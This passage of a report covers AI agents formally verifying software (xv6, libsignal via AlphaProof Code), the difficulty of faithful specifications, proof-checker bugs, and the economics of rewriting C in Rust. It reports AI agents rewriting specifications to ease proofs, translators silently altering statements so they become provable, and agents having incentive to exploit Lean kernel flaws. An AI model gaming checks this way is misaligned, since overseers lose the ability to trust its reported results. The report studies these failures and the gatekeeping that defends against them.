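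Neither measure would have caught the worst case. The agents had proved that the file system survives a crash, but the theorem was useless, though true, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers had not read all of it and found out only when they asked whether the project was finished.

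People therefore have to read the theorem and the definitions it uses. For xv6 these come to about 4,600 lines, plus 21,000 for the official processor model, out of 1.6 million lines in total. People also have to test the model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences from their model. Most were harmless, but in the model a disk carried out requests in order, which a real disk may not do. They also found and fixed a bug in the official processor model.

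Designing a proof remains a job for experts. Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing the abstractions that keep a large proof manageable. Several times they added definitions for days without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers discarded the work and restarted with more precise instructions. The libraries in Anthropic's project may suit agents better, since they are smaller, single-threaded and share the same kind of specification.

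### Who maintains the proofs

A proof about machine code applies to one exact sequence of bytes. If a programmer adds a line to one function, the functions after it move to new addresses, and every instruction that refers to them changes. A new compiler version can have the same effect even if the source is unchanged. If a Linux distribution compiles a library with its own settings, the original proof does not apply to the resulting program.

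This would make such proofs hopeless for human experts to maintain. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated theirs to a new version of xv6 26 times. Among the 25 updates they could measure, the median took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the programmers had added a check that changed what a function was supposed to do. seL4's experts needed two or three days to repair their proof after a small local optimisation. However, many of the xv6 changes were minor, and the people who asked for the repairs had designed the proof. Changes to the specification took much longer because they often affected many other files.

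If each of the 239 entry points took 35 minutes to repair, a new version of all 123 libraries would need about 140 hours of agent time. The proofs must also be rechecked, which takes 81 minutes for the xv6 proof on a 24-core machine. At that rate, checking 180 million lines would take about six days. A large company could easily afford this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had an agent convert their proof to Lean, which halved its length and made checking about five times faster.

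It is less clear who would do the work. Many of these libraries depend on a few volunteers, who are unlikely to know Rocq and could not read 630,000 lines of it in any case. They would need to trust somebody else's agents and computers, or run their own. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the maintainers must also accept the patch, because otherwise the proof applies to a version that nobody distributes. Other researchers can at least build on the published proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper on describing a program's environment precisely enough for agents to verify the program, already does.

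Maintaining a proof has a benefit that maintaining a test suite lacks. If a change lets some input crash the program, no agent can repair the proof without weakening the theorem, so a failed repair gives developers a warning before the release. But a repair can also fail because the agent wasn't good enough, and somebody has to decide which it is. An urgent security fix should ship before the proof is repaired, because attackers with AI can exploit an unpatched bug within days. Users then have an unproved version for a few hours if the repair goes well, and for much longer if nobody is responsible for it.

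## Signal: proving security properties, and the problem of the specification

A proof that a library never crashes doesn't cover most of what people want from a messaging app, which could run without a fault and still send every message to a stranger. On November 10, 2026, the AI laboratory Google DeepMind published proofs of stronger properties for Signal, an encrypted messaging app whose protocol WhatsApp and Google Messages also use. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how AI agents proved that the unmodified code of libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation, protects messages in several specific ways.

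Signal's developers wrote libsignal mainly in Rust, so the compiler prevents most memory errors. An attacker is more likely to exploit a logic bug, and someone has to specify the security properties the protocol should have before those bugs can be ruled out.

### How AlphaProof Code works

AlphaProof Code divides the work so that the agents writing the proofs cannot change what they must prove. An agent guided by people turns Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to the DeepMind announcement that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

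The proofs also need a model of the processor. DeepMind's model defines what each instruction does on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design in most phones. As in Anthropic's project, the proofs are therefore about compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler.

A team of prover agents then works without human guidance. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms it against the approved specification. This prevents the provers from rewriting specifications to make the proofs easier, as agents did in the xv6 project.

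The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, and close to the total for xv6. (The web summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, mentions only "over three million lines", perhaps from a different way of counting.)

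The agents also audited the finished work and marked about 1 percent of it for people to recheck. If that means 1 percent of 6.5 million lines, it is 65,000 lines, more than the trusted part. Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines and asked who was going to read it all. By that measure the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, which nobody needs to read because Lean checks them. The trusted lines, which people do need to read, would fill nearly three and are much harder to read than a novel.

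### Forward secrecy

One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that messages stay secret even if someone later steals a user's long-term keys. Without it, an eavesdropper could record encrypted messages for years and read them all after stealing one phone.

Signal achieves it with temporary keys. Each key has a secret half and a public half. Two people can each combine their own secret half with the other's public half to get a shared secret. An eavesdropper who has only the public halves cannot compute it.

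Suppose Alice wants to write to Bob, who is offline. Bob has a long-term identity key. He has used it to sign a temporary key, called a prekey, which he left on Signal's server. Alice also has an identity key, and she creates a one-off key for the conversation. In X3DH, an older version of Signal's handshake, she derives the encryption key from three shared secrets (ignoring an optional fourth), and an attacker would need all three to derive the same key.

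The table shows which of them an attacker can compute after stealing both identity keys. It also shows what happens if the attacker replaced Bob's prekey with their own before Alice fetched it.

| Shared secret made from | Real prekey, after the theft | Attacker's prekey, before the theft | Attacker's prekey, after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's identity key and Bob's prekey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
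| Alice's one-off key and Bob's identity key | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alice's one-off key and Bob's prekey | No | Yes | Yes |

The last secret protects the message once both sides have deleted their temporary keys, but only if Alice used Bob's real prekey. If she used the attacker's, the message is safe only until somebody steals Bob's identity key. Alice's app therefore has to check Bob's signature on the prekey and stop if the signature is invalid.

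Symbolic Software (2026), the company behind a protocol-checking tool called Verifpal, tested what happens without that check. It took a model of Signal and deleted one question mark, so that Alice still verified the signature but ignored the answer. One of the model's six security properties then failed, a confidentiality property. In Rust, the same mistake might look like this:

```rust
let ok = verify(&bob_identity, &bob_prekey, &signature);
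// missing: if !ok { return Err(BadSignature); }
let key = derive_key(&my_keys, &bob_identity, &bob_prekey);
```

The compiler warns that `ok` is never used but still compiles the program. Every read and write stays within bounds and the function never crashes, so neither CHERI nor Fil-C would stop it, and a fuzzer watching for crashes would find nothing. The app works exactly as before between honest users.

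Similar mistakes occur in real code. A few malformed public keys produce a shared secret of zero whatever the other person's secret half is, so a program has to reject a shared secret of zero. In February 2026, Symbolic Software reported that hpke-rs, a cryptographic library that one of Signal's packages depends on, lacked this check, and that the omission completely broke the library's forward secrecy. The report gives one side of a public dispute, and it does not show that anyone could read Signal messages.

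After the handshake, Signal gives each message its own key. In simplified form, both phones hold a chain key *c*<sub>*i*</sub> and compute

message key *k*<sub>*i*</sub> = *F*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>) and next chain key *c*<sub>*i*+1</sub> = *G*(*c*<sub>*i*</sub>)

and then delete the old values. *F* and *G* are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A thief who steals *c*<sub>5</sub> can work out the keys for message 5 and later ones in that chain, but not for message 4. The phones also keep mixing in new shared secrets, which eventually locks the thief out again. This is called post-compromise security, and DeepMind's agents proved it as well. Code that forgot to delete *c*<sub>4</sub> would be memory-safe and would deliver every message correctly, yet it would break forward secrecy.

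### What DeepMind proved, and what it assumed

Signal's current protocol uses a newer handshake, PQXDH, and changes keys with the Triple Ratchet. Both are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break older public-key encryption. The agents proved ten theorems about libsignal 0.105.4 and a companion library, compiled for ARM Linux, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026).

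Some of the proofs are symbolic. They treat encryption as a perfect box that nobody can open without the key, and consider every way an attacker could intercept, replay and combine messages. Others are computational, which means they treat messages as strings of bits and limit an attacker's chance of success. In a typical computational proof, the attacker chooses two messages, the program encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which. For any feasible attacker, the theorem then states something like

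probability of a correct guess ≤ ½ + *ε*<sub>1</sub> + *ε*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each *ε* reflects the chance of breaking one building block, such as the cipher or the signature scheme. For forward secrecy, the attacker also receives the long-term keys before guessing. The theorem does not show that any *ε* is small. If a mathematician broke the cipher tomorrow, the theorem would still be true but would no longer protect anyone.

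The protocol's protection against quantum computers is narrower than its name suggests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs, including the proof of forward secrecy, cover only attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret from a future quantum attacker.

DeepMind verified a small command-line tool, linked with libsignal, that sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs do not cover key generation, group chats, people who use several devices, or leaks through timing and power use. They also do not cover the Android and iPhone apps, though the researchers expect the results to carry over if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. The proofs are not evidence about WhatsApp's code, because WhatsApp has its own software.

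Another common assumption is that Alice has Bob's real identity key. Symbolic Software modelled Signal with and without that assumption. With authentic keys, five of six properties held. The sixth failed because Bob can't fully authenticate Alice's first message until the two have exchanged replies, which is a documented limitation. Without authentic keys, all six failed. Signal lets users compare a "safety number" to confirm each other's keys, but a proof can't ensure that they do.

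The analysis found no new vulnerabilities. People had already helped Signal with formal analysis, and DeepMind built partly on that work. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes how the company helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH, then worked on a later part of the protocol from the start of its design. Researchers had also checked the machine code of protocols before, and Nasrabadi's (2025) doctoral thesis at Saarland University presents a framework for doing so on ARM and RISC-V. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim something more specific, the first proofs that connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

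DeepMind tested whether the method could tell good code from bad by putting two long-fixed Signal bugs back into copies of the program. In both cases, the method produced a checked proof that the faulty program violated one of the security theorems. Such a proof is better evidence of a flaw than a failed attempt to prove the program secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough.

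### Proofs about the wrong model

Like any proof checker, Lean can't confirm that the definitions describe the real program, or that the theorem states the property people wanted to prove. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, checking these two things has become the main difficulty.

They give the example of a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no thread can block the others. Somebody also has to decide whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations happen in a single step that no other thread can interrupt.

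A formal model of a program can be wrong if an AI writes it from its own understanding of the code. SysMoBench, a benchmark for such models, asked Claude to model the part of the database etcd that keeps several servers in agreement, which uses a published method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

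In another of the team's examples, a model of the coordination service ZooKeeper stored votes incorrectly. If server 3 votes for A and then switches to B, the real code replaces the first vote with the second, because it keeps only one vote per server. The model kept a set of all votes received, so it recorded server 3 as having voted for both. A proof about that model might therefore rule out an outcome that is possible in the real code, or show a problem that the real code can't have.

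### True theorems that promise nothing

A statement can be wrong even if the model is right. Cornish and colleagues (2026), whose FaithformBench paper Tolmach and Klaus discuss, gave AI systems some deliberately false steps to translate into Lean. One was "3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> is 9 × 3<sup>*x*</sup>. A system called Kimina produced this:

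```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` restricts *x* to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9 and larger numbers, none of which is 5, so the hypothesis `h` is impossible. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. It would also accept a version ending in 52. The original step was about a real number *x* of roughly 1.46, for which the conclusion is false.

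The useless theorem about xv6's file system had a milder form of the same defect, since it assumed a disk that no real machine has. A proof about Signal could have this defect too. If a faulty specification made every signature check fail, no conversation would start and Alice would never send a message. Forward secrecy would then hold trivially, because there would be no messages to keep secret.

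In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring *p* + *q* = *n*, the statement in effect required (*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0, using Lean's usual subtraction for whole numbers, which cannot go below zero. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even *n* from 6 up, because a subtraction such as 6 − 20 counts as 0. Lean's checkers accepted the proof. Trying the statement on actual numbers exposed the flaw at once, since it was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers tested.

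The same subtraction could make the specification of `handle` wrong. The specification requires a valid message to satisfy `n` ≤ `len` − 1, and if `len` is 0, the meaning of this condition depends on how the arithmetic handles 0 − 1.

| Arithmetic | Value of `len` − 1 | Values of `n` that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integers | −1 | None |
| Lean's natural numbers | 0 | Only 0 |
| C's `size_t` on a 64-bit machine | 2<sup>64</sup> − 1 | All |

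The specification also requires `len` ≥ 1, which prevents the problem. An AI agent or a programmer tidying the specification might remove that condition because it would be redundant in ordinary arithmetic.

### How often AI gets specifications wrong

Several research groups have measured this, and Tolmach and Klaus collect their results.

| What the AI wrote | Passed the automatic check | Matched what it should describe |
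|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level mathematical statements in Lean | 89.5% compiled | 60.5% faithful |
| Models of real distributed systems (SysMoBench) | Nearly 100% for syntax | About 46% conformance to the code |

If both percentages for the mathematical statements are shares of the same total, about a third of the statements that compiled differed in meaning from the original. FaithformBench found silent corrections like the one above in every specially trained translator it tested. The translators that did best on correct statements made these corrections most often, probably because they had learned to produce statements that can be proved.

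Another paper studied specifications that language models wrote for Verus, which checks Rust programs. Some left out necessary assumptions about the input, some allowed wrong outputs and others rejected correct ones. Language models acting as judges missed a quarter of these failures. If such a judge reviewed 1,000 statements of which 395 were unfaithful, as in the mathematical study, it would pass about 99 of the unfaithful ones. Even if it rejected none of the faithful ones, 14 percent of what it passed would be unfaithful. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different tasks, but it suggests that AI review alone is not enough for software on which people's safety depends.

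These figures describe what happens when a model writes specifications largely unsupervised, which is how most small projects would use one, since few have a cryptographer available. They are not error rates for AlphaProof Code, because people helped to write its specifications and then reviewed them.

### Errors in the checker

Proof assistants also contain bugs. Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, acknowledges in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. He published two accounts of such flaws in August 2026. Lean could accept an incorrect proof that exploited such a flaw, so an agent rewarded only for getting proofs accepted has a reason to look for one.

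Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that its checking method is consistent. Bugs in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche, so the developers had AI translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both the Lean and Rust compilers.

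This makes a false proof much less likely to be accepted, but it doesn't check whether the theorem is stated correctly. Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, passed all six kernel checks.

Mathematicians have the same difficulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post says that Lean code carries real information, but that readers should test AI-written code first, and in many cases nobody has yet done so systematically.

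### Ways to get the specification right

The obvious remedy is to keep the trusted part small and have people read it. Because Lean checked the rest, DeepMind's experts could concentrate on 26,000 lines, which is still a lot to read. Reviewers also need to know which lines matter, since people overlooked the bad assumption about xv6's disk even though an agent had written it down.

Tolmach and Klaus recommend producing the model by mechanical translation, using a tool that people have verified or tested independently. If such a tool mistranslates one kind of instruction, its developers can fix the rule and correct every translation at once, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time. Starting from machine code, as DeepMind and Anthropic did, requires a model of the processor instead. Developers can test either kind of model with differential fuzzing.

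Specifications can be tested too. Running one on a few ordinary cases would have exposed the fake Goldbach statement. To catch an impossible hypothesis, someone can try to prove that at least one real situation satisfies it, for example that Alice and Bob can complete a conversation. Putting known bugs back into the code, as DeepMind did, checks that a theorem is strong enough to exclude them, because a specification too weak to forbid the bugs would leave no violation to prove. But DeepMind tried this with only two bugs, and EconoTimes reports violations of symbolic theorems only, so the test is weaker evidence about the computational theorems.

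Some programs already have a careful specification to verify against. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how the company is writing new code for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library that Windows and Azure use, in safe Rust and verifying it in Lean. The specifications come from published standards that many experts have read. Apple also turned to proofs for its new encryption code after ordinary testing had missed flaws, AppleInsider reported in May 2026. Most software has no such standard. A company's billing system, for example, is often defined only by its code and what the staff remember.

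For these programs, developers can start with properties that need little specification, such as the absence of crashes, which Claude proved for the 123 libraries. The same statement of that property applies to hundreds of programs, so it is worth having experts examine it closely. But a version of Signal that ignored Bob's signature would also satisfy it.

Specifying properties like forward secrecy still requires someone who understands what users expect. Google calls its approach computationally demanding, and Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software, VPNLab.io reports.

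## What patching, rewriting and verifying cost, and what they buy

Nobody will prove all the world's software correct soon, so companies and governments have to choose which code to patch, which to rewrite and which to verify. The choice depends on what each method costs, how many bugs it removes, and how much harm an attacker could do with the bugs that remain.

### Prices per line

| Work | Price per line | What the price covers |
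|---|---|---|
| Rewriting C by hand | $1,000 | An industry estimate for a billion lines |
| Translating C with AI, the Great Refactor's goal | $1 | Staff, services and administration |
| Translating Bun with AI | $0.31 per old line, $0.17 per new line | Model fees only |
| Writing seL4 and its first proof | $362 | Mostly the experts' time |
| Repeating that work on a new kernel | $127 | The same, as estimated by seL4's developers |
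| Proving the xv6 kernel with AI | About $21 | Model fees and two researchers' time |

The $1,000-a-line price is an estimate that Wallach quotes without naming its source. The $1 price is a target from Bradley and Sastry's proposal to translate 100 million lines for $100 million. The xv6 figure assumes a researcher costs $200,000 a year and the agents' work costs $29,000 at list prices.

AI has cut the cost of writing code much more than the cost of checking it. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, draws this lesson from Anthropic's move of one of its main services from Python to Rust. Python is already memory-safe, so the project is evidence about cost and speed, not about memory errors.

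Large rewrites have nevertheless become common. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that agents moved Bun's 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days, and that GitHub ported the software behind its Copilot coding agent in three months. The new Copilot code has 800,000 lines. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents".

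*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement with a still more ambitious goal, which was to remove all the company's C and C++ by 2030 at a rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, that is 2 cents a line. Microsoft later described the work as long-term research, according to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*. The consultancy doubts that AI will ever do such a job by itself, because it performs worse as tasks get longer. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot weaken that argument, but people directed both, and neither is close in size to the 50 million lines of C++ in Windows.

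### The defences side by side

| Defence | Removes or blocks | Leaves | Can add | Who must act, and how long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching with AI and patching | Memory errors and logic bugs that the search finds | Bugs that the search misses | Faulty fixes | Developers, then every user who has to update; days to months per fix |
| Writing new code in Rust | Nearly all memory errors in new code | All the bugs in old code | The usual logic bugs of new code | Developers; years before the benefit is large |
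| Translating old code into Rust | Nearly all memory errors in the translated code | Old logic bugs, and errors in unsafe code | New logic bugs | Translators, testers, maintainers and users who switch; weeks to years |
| CHERI and memory tagging | Most exploits of memory errors | The errors themselves, which now cause crashes | Some loss of speed | Chip makers, then everyone who buys a new device; years |
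| Fil-C | Most exploits of memory errors | The same crashes | A large loss of speed in bad cases | Whoever compiles the program; days for simple programs |
| Formal proof | Every bug that the theorem rules out | Anything outside the theorem | Proofs to repair after each change | Verification experts and maintainers; weeks to years |

The first search for bugs costs little, but developers have to keep paying to find and fix more. Before the rewrite, Bun's developers ran its tests with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed the program around the clock. Even so, one release fixed a long list of memory errors, including several use-after-free bugs in the compression and networking code. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, writes that the team could have kept fixing such bugs one at a time forever.

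These defences also work well together. A team can patch a C library this month, compile it with Fil-C where speed matters little, and translate it next year. How much the team spends on each step should therefore depend on the risk that remains after the cheaper ones.

### When a rewrite is worth its price

A defence is worth buying when

*C* < (*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *D*

Here *C* is the full cost of the defence, including upkeep. The chance that attackers compromise the software over some period is *p*<sub>0</sub> without the defence and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it, and *D* is the damage they would do if they succeeded. The risk from any bugs that the defence adds must be included in *p*<sub>1</sub>.

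Take a C library of 50,000 lines, slightly smaller than the compression library zlib. The following numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the rule works:

- Over ten years, there is a 10 percent chance that attackers exploit a memory error in the library and do serious damage.
- A Rust version cuts this chance to 1 percent, but its new logic bugs add another 1 percent, so the total chance falls by 8 percentage points.
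- A serious attack costs all the library's users together $100 million.
- Testing the new version, auditing it and getting people to switch costs $1 million, whoever writes it.

The rewrite then saves an expected $8 million. Doing it by hand costs $51 million, including $1 million for checking and switching, so it is worthwhile only if an attack would cause more than $638 million in damage. Even Heartbleed might not have reached that threshold, since Bradley and Sastry cite a common estimate of $500 million or more for its cleanup. At $1 a line, the same rewrite costs $1.05 million in total and is worthwhile if an attack would cause more than about $13 million in damage.

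Checking now makes up 95 percent of the cost, but skipping it would be a mistake. The developers would save $1 million, but if the unaudited version had enough new logic bugs to add 5 percentage points of risk instead of 1, the library's users would face another $4 million of expected damage.

### What changes as AI makes each task cheaper

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In one case, AI makes attacks cheaper and every chance of compromise triples. In another, AI makes patching cheaper and defenders fix enough bugs to halve every chance, at the same cost for the C and Rust versions. The last two columns show the expected saving minus the cost of the rewrite.

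| Situation | Fall in chance of compromise | Expected saving | Net result by hand | Net result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 8 points | $8 million | −$43 million | +$7 million |
| Cheaper attacks | 24 points | $24 million | −$27 million | +$23 million |
| Cheaper patching | 4 points | $4 million | −$47 million | +$3 million |
| Both | 12 points | $12 million | −$39 million | +$11 million |

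AI attackers alone would not justify rewriting this library by hand. In every row of the table, the rewrite is justified only because translation has become cheaper. Cheaper patching weakens the case for a rewrite because it makes the old C version safer, so a project with good AI bug-finding and fast updates has less reason to hurry than one with neither.

A cheaper proof could justify verifying the code after the rewrite. The rewrite leaves a 2 percent chance of compromise, or $2 million in expected damage, so a proof that removed all of that risk would be worth at most $2 million. A proof for 50,000 lines would cost about $1.1 million at the xv6 price of $21 a line, which is below that limit, but $18 million at seL4's $362 a line, which is far above it.

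The price per line may not stay the same for bigger programs, however. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues from limited data that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the amount of code. Using seL4 as the reference, it estimates that a program of *n* lines takes

20 × (*n* / 10,000)<sup>2</sup> person-years

to verify without AI. That is 500 person-years for the 50,000-line library, and 320 million for the Linux kernel's 40 million lines. The essay thought AI would most plausibly speed this up by 3 to 10 times over the next few years.

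The formula gives 8.9 person-years for a kernel the size of xv6, but the two researchers finished the xv6 proof in little more than half a person-year, about 16 times faster. At that speed, the 50,000-line library would still take 31 person-years and cost over $6 million, too much for a proof worth $2 million. But Anthropic and Theorem covered parts of 123 libraries in a few weeks by proving only that the code doesn't crash. Modest theorems about separate libraries seem to avoid the worst of the growth in cost, because each proof stays small enough to handle by itself.

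### How many attacks use memory errors

The example starts from attacks that exploit a memory error, but most break-ins don't exploit one. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that attackers first got in with stolen or guessed credentials in 22 percent of breaches, by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 percent, and through phishing in 16 percent.

Only some exploited vulnerabilities are memory errors, and the share depends on the software. In *Rust Won't Save Us* (2024), the security company Horizon3.ai examined a selection of the 2023 entries in CISA's public catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and attributed about a fifth of them to memory errors. By contrast, Google's Project Zero team counted 58 zero-days that attackers had used in 2021, and 39 (67 percent) were memory corruption.

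The two counts cover different targets. CISA's catalogue includes many servers, firewalls and other products that businesses run, where attackers can often inject commands or bypass logins. Project Zero's list mostly covered browsers, phones and operating systems, which have fewer flaws of this kind.

If 20 percent of breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability, and between a fifth and two-thirds of those vulnerabilities are memory errors, then between 4 and 13 percent of breaches begin with a memory error. This estimate is rough, because attackers may use one bug against thousands of victims and another against a single person. It also leaves out memory errors that attackers exploit after they have broken in. All these figures predate AI models that can write exploits.

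### The case against spending on memory safety

Sceptics can argue from these numbers that memory safety gets too much attention. If it prevents about one breach in ten at best, a company might gain more from issuing hardware login keys, which make stolen passwords useless, or from installing updates sooner. Both are available now and require no code changes.

Some of the best-known vulnerabilities also support the sceptics. The Log4j flaw of 2021, which attackers exploited worldwide, was in a library written in Java, a memory-safe language. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge this, but their table of memory-safety vulnerabilities contains another example, CVE-2019-10149, which they wrongly describe as a heap overflow. This bug was in Exim, which ran on 57 percent of public mail servers at the time, and it let attackers run commands by putting them in an email address. It involved no memory corruption,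 so a faithful rewrite in Rust would have preserved it.

A rewrite can make matters worse, as the 44 faults catalogued in Ubuntu's Rust tools showed. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, is open to Rust but points out that it won't fix logic errors, Botmonster Tech reports. Memory-safe code can also fail in ways that hurt its users. Wallach traces an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 to a Rust program that panicked because an expected value was missing. Rust also wouldn't prevent attacks such as Spectre, which extract secrets from processor timing.

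The last objection is that attackers adapt. Bradley and Sastry expect them to turn to other methods, especially social engineering, as memory errors become rarer. This makes *p*<sub>1</sub> in the decision rule higher than we would estimate just by counting the removed bugs.

### Why memory errors still matter in browsers, phones and kernels

The average breach is a poor guide to these programs. Even a careful person whose hardware login key protects them from most phishing can't avoid a memory error in the code that their phone uses to decode an incoming image. An attacker who wants to take over an up-to-date phone without its owner's help usually has to corrupt memory, and Project Zero's list reflects this.

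The damage can also be far above average. An attacker can use a browser bug against everyone who uses that browser, and an escape from a virtual machine may expose the data of every customer on the same computer. When *D* is that large, a small reduction in the chance of compromise can justify a considerable expense.

Attackers also often use stolen passwords and memory errors in the same attack. A password for an ordinary account gives an intruder limited access. A memory error in the kernel can turn that access into full control, and Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits of this kind. Breach statistics that record only the first step would count such an attack as a password theft.

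Past figures also reflect how much work each kind of attack took at the time. Attackers had little reason to spend months on a memory exploit when a phishing email would do. AI has greatly reduced the work needed to develop a memory exploit, which should increase the number of attacks that use memory errors. But AI also helps attackers write persuasive emails and find logic bugs, so it isn't clear whether the share of attacks that use memory errors will rise.

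The sceptics are right that better logins and faster updates should come first for much ordinary business software. Their case is weak for code that runs on billions of devices and processes untrusted data, where C and C++ are most common.

### The Great Refactor

Bradley and Sastry published their proposal in August 2025 through the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They want a temporary non-profit to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. It would choose libraries that many programs depend on, that have few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation. It would also help maintainers take over the new code and persuade Linux distributions to use it.

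They estimate that the project would save about $2 billion. This assumes that 70 percent of vulnerabilities are memory errors, that attackers exploit about 0.5 percent of vulnerabilities, that each incident costs $4.8 million on average, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Avoiding one memory error then saves

0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

A saving of $2 billion implies about 74,000 memory errors in the 100 million lines, or 740 per million. That is close to Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++, but Google's figure includes bugs that developers fixed long ago. Many of the libraries are decades old, and translation saves money only on the bugs that remain.

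The proposal would recover its $100 million even if it prevented only about 3,700 memory errors, or 37 per million lines, which is one-twentieth of the implied number. The calculation may also understate the benefit of preventing rare disasters, because it assigns each exploited vulnerability the cost of one average incident, and Heartbleed alone cost about 100 times that.

The budget is less convincing. Bradley and Sastry expect to spend about 70 percent of it on expert staff and describe a team of tens of people. If 50 people worked for five years, each would be responsible for 400,000 lines a year, or about 1,800 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that speed, so the price of $1 a line depends on software doing nearly all the checking. The 113 issues Zellic found in Ubuntu's Rust tools suggest how much a lighter review could miss.

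The technology has advanced faster than the proposal's funding. daily.dev, summarising an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with supervision, and that finding the $100 million is one of the remaining challenges. Companies have since translated programs more than a hundred times that size, but they own those programs and have good reason to pay for the work.

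Smaller public projects are under way. DARPA's TRACTOR programme started work in June 2025 with six teams, according to Wallach. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one of them, from four universities in the United States and Britain, received $5 million. Wallach says it is too early to name a winner, and he expects translating the code to be easier than producing evidence that the translation works. Developers will abandon their old C code only if somebody can show that the new code does the same job, and many old programs have few tests.

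Canonical is paying for research too. Its post *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026) says that rewriting mature C has long been expensive and risky. The company's three-year project with the University of Bristol aims to translate programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, according to Linuxiac's *Canonical Backs New Project to Translate Large C Codebases Into Safe Rust*. The project's test cases are AppArmor and snap-confine, which restrict what other software on Ubuntu may do.

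### Who pays for volunteers' code

Some widely used software depends on a few people to fix it, and they gain almost nothing from the damage they prevent. OpenSSL had five core developers when Heartbleed was disclosed, and the bug left at least half a million servers vulnerable. Dnsmasq, a small network program in most Linux distributions and many home routers, had one main maintainer when researchers found several buffer overflows in it in 2017.

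The earlier example shows why its users don't pay instead. Suppose one company that uses the 50,000-line library would lose $4.8 million in an attack. An 8-point fall in the chance of compromise is worth $384,000 to that company, which is less than the $1.05 million a careful AI rewrite costs. Three such companies together would gain more than the rewrite costs, but each would do better if the other two paid, because the finished library is free for everyone.

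Several kinds of funder can get round this problem. A very large user may gain enough to pay alone, as Google did with giflib. Bradley and Sastry want the US government to provide $50 million to $75 million and technology companies to contribute 30 to 40 percent of the total. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity linked to the AI company, plans to commit up to billions of dollars to protecting society from AI risks, including cyberattacks, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

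*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes that charities pay to train more verification experts and send them to harden important systems. These systems would include some commercial products whose makers have too little incentive to harden them, such as industrial control systems and the software that small banks and hospitals use.

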